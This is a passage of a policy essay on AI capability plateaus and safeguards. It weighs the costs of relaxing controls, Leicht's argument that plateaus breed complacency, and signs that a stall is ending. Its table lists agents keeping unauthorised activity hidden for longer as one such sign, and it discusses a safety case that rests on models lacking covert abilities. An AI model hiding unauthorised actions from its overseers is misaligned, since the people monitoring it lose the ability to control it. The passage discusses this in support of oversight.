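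Mistaking a stall for a lag can also leave people less protected. A government that expected AI to automate alignment research soon might train too few researchers. If AI's judgment then stalled, the shortage would take years to correct. A company preparing for a takeover by autonomous AI might neglect safeguards against criminals who were already using its models.

Whether to keep a safeguard depends on how much each possible error would cost, as well as which is more likely. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year. If the ability is still improving, dropping the safeguard would raise the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by five percentage points, an expected loss of $5 billion a year. If the ability has stalled, suppose dropping it would do no harm. People should then keep the safeguard unless they are more than 80% sure that the ability has stalled. If the safeguard cost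 $6 billion a year, it wouldn't be worth keeping even if they were certain that the ability was still improving.

A sensible rule would therefore require more evidence for relaxing safeguards than for restoring them. Developers could wait for two periods without progress before treating an ability as stalled, but tighten controls after one credible sign of progress. They would sometimes react to a false alarm, which would be acceptable if the controls were temporary and easy to apply. Safeguards that are easy to apply, such as logging what agents do, should stay in place throughout.

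Experts can misjudge the pace of AI progress in either direction. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Zinner reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its listing documents that it had previously recognised such an acceleration only after it happened.

### How a plateau could weaken support for precaution

A real plateau could also make people less willing to prepare for its end. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) argues that politicians may become complacent when they see little progress, while companies press them to remove rules to revive it. The public may also treat the plateau as proof that earlier warnings were false, and distrust new warnings from the same people.

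Meanwhile, the conditions for fast progress could improve. Leicht expects computing to keep getting cheaper during a plateau, because many other industries need it. If its price halved every two years, the same budget would buy eight times as much computing after a six-year plateau. A new method could then advance much faster than it would have at the start of the plateau.

Adoption during a plateau could also make the change more sudden. Early chatbots had many faults, but few people depended on them. By the end of a plateau, companies might already have connected AI to their payments, customer records and software. A model that could finally work reliably for weeks might get access to all of these in a routine update, before anyone had discovered its weaknesses.

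Leicht recommends that people who warn about AI admit that progress might pause, and that governments build the expertise to monitor it. Those who base their case on demonstrated abilities would also lose less credibility if progress stalled. A warning that AI agents will soon run whole companies might look foolish after a three-year stall, but the stall wouldn't change what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

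### Signs that a stall is ending

No single sign would be conclusive, because each could have another cause.

| Sign | What it might mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents complete longer tasks at 80% success, on a fixed set of tasks and at a fixed cost | Reliable unaided work is improving again | Training on similar tasks |
| People correct agents less often, and the finished work is just as good | Agents need less supervision | Easier tasks |
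| Agents abandon a failing plan and find a better one | Agency or research judgment is improving | Better instructions or software |
| Reviewers who don't know the source accept more AI-designed experiments | Research judgment is improving | Designs that look better than they are |
| AI research speeds up more than the remaining human work should allow | People are doing less of the essential work | More staff or computing |
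| Agents keep unauthorised activity hidden for longer | Agents are better at long-term planning | Weaker monitoring |

Comparing measured research speed with its limit is a useful check. In the earlier example, people still did a fifth of the work, which limited the speed-up to fivefold. A reliably measured tenfold speed-up would mean that their share had shrunk or that something else had changed.

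Some signs may appear inside companies long before the public sees them. The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. NDTV quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

Anthropic's safety case could weaken if a stall ended. Its August risk report begins the argument about misalignment with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and it lists sudden changes in relevant abilities among the report's limitations. If agents became much better at long tasks, Anthropic would have to test that claim again before relying on it.

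Evaluators who work inside the companies could see such changes early. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees', and proposed requiring such evaluators by law. They would be most useful during a stall if they could run the same tests on every new internal model and publish the results without waiting for the model's release.
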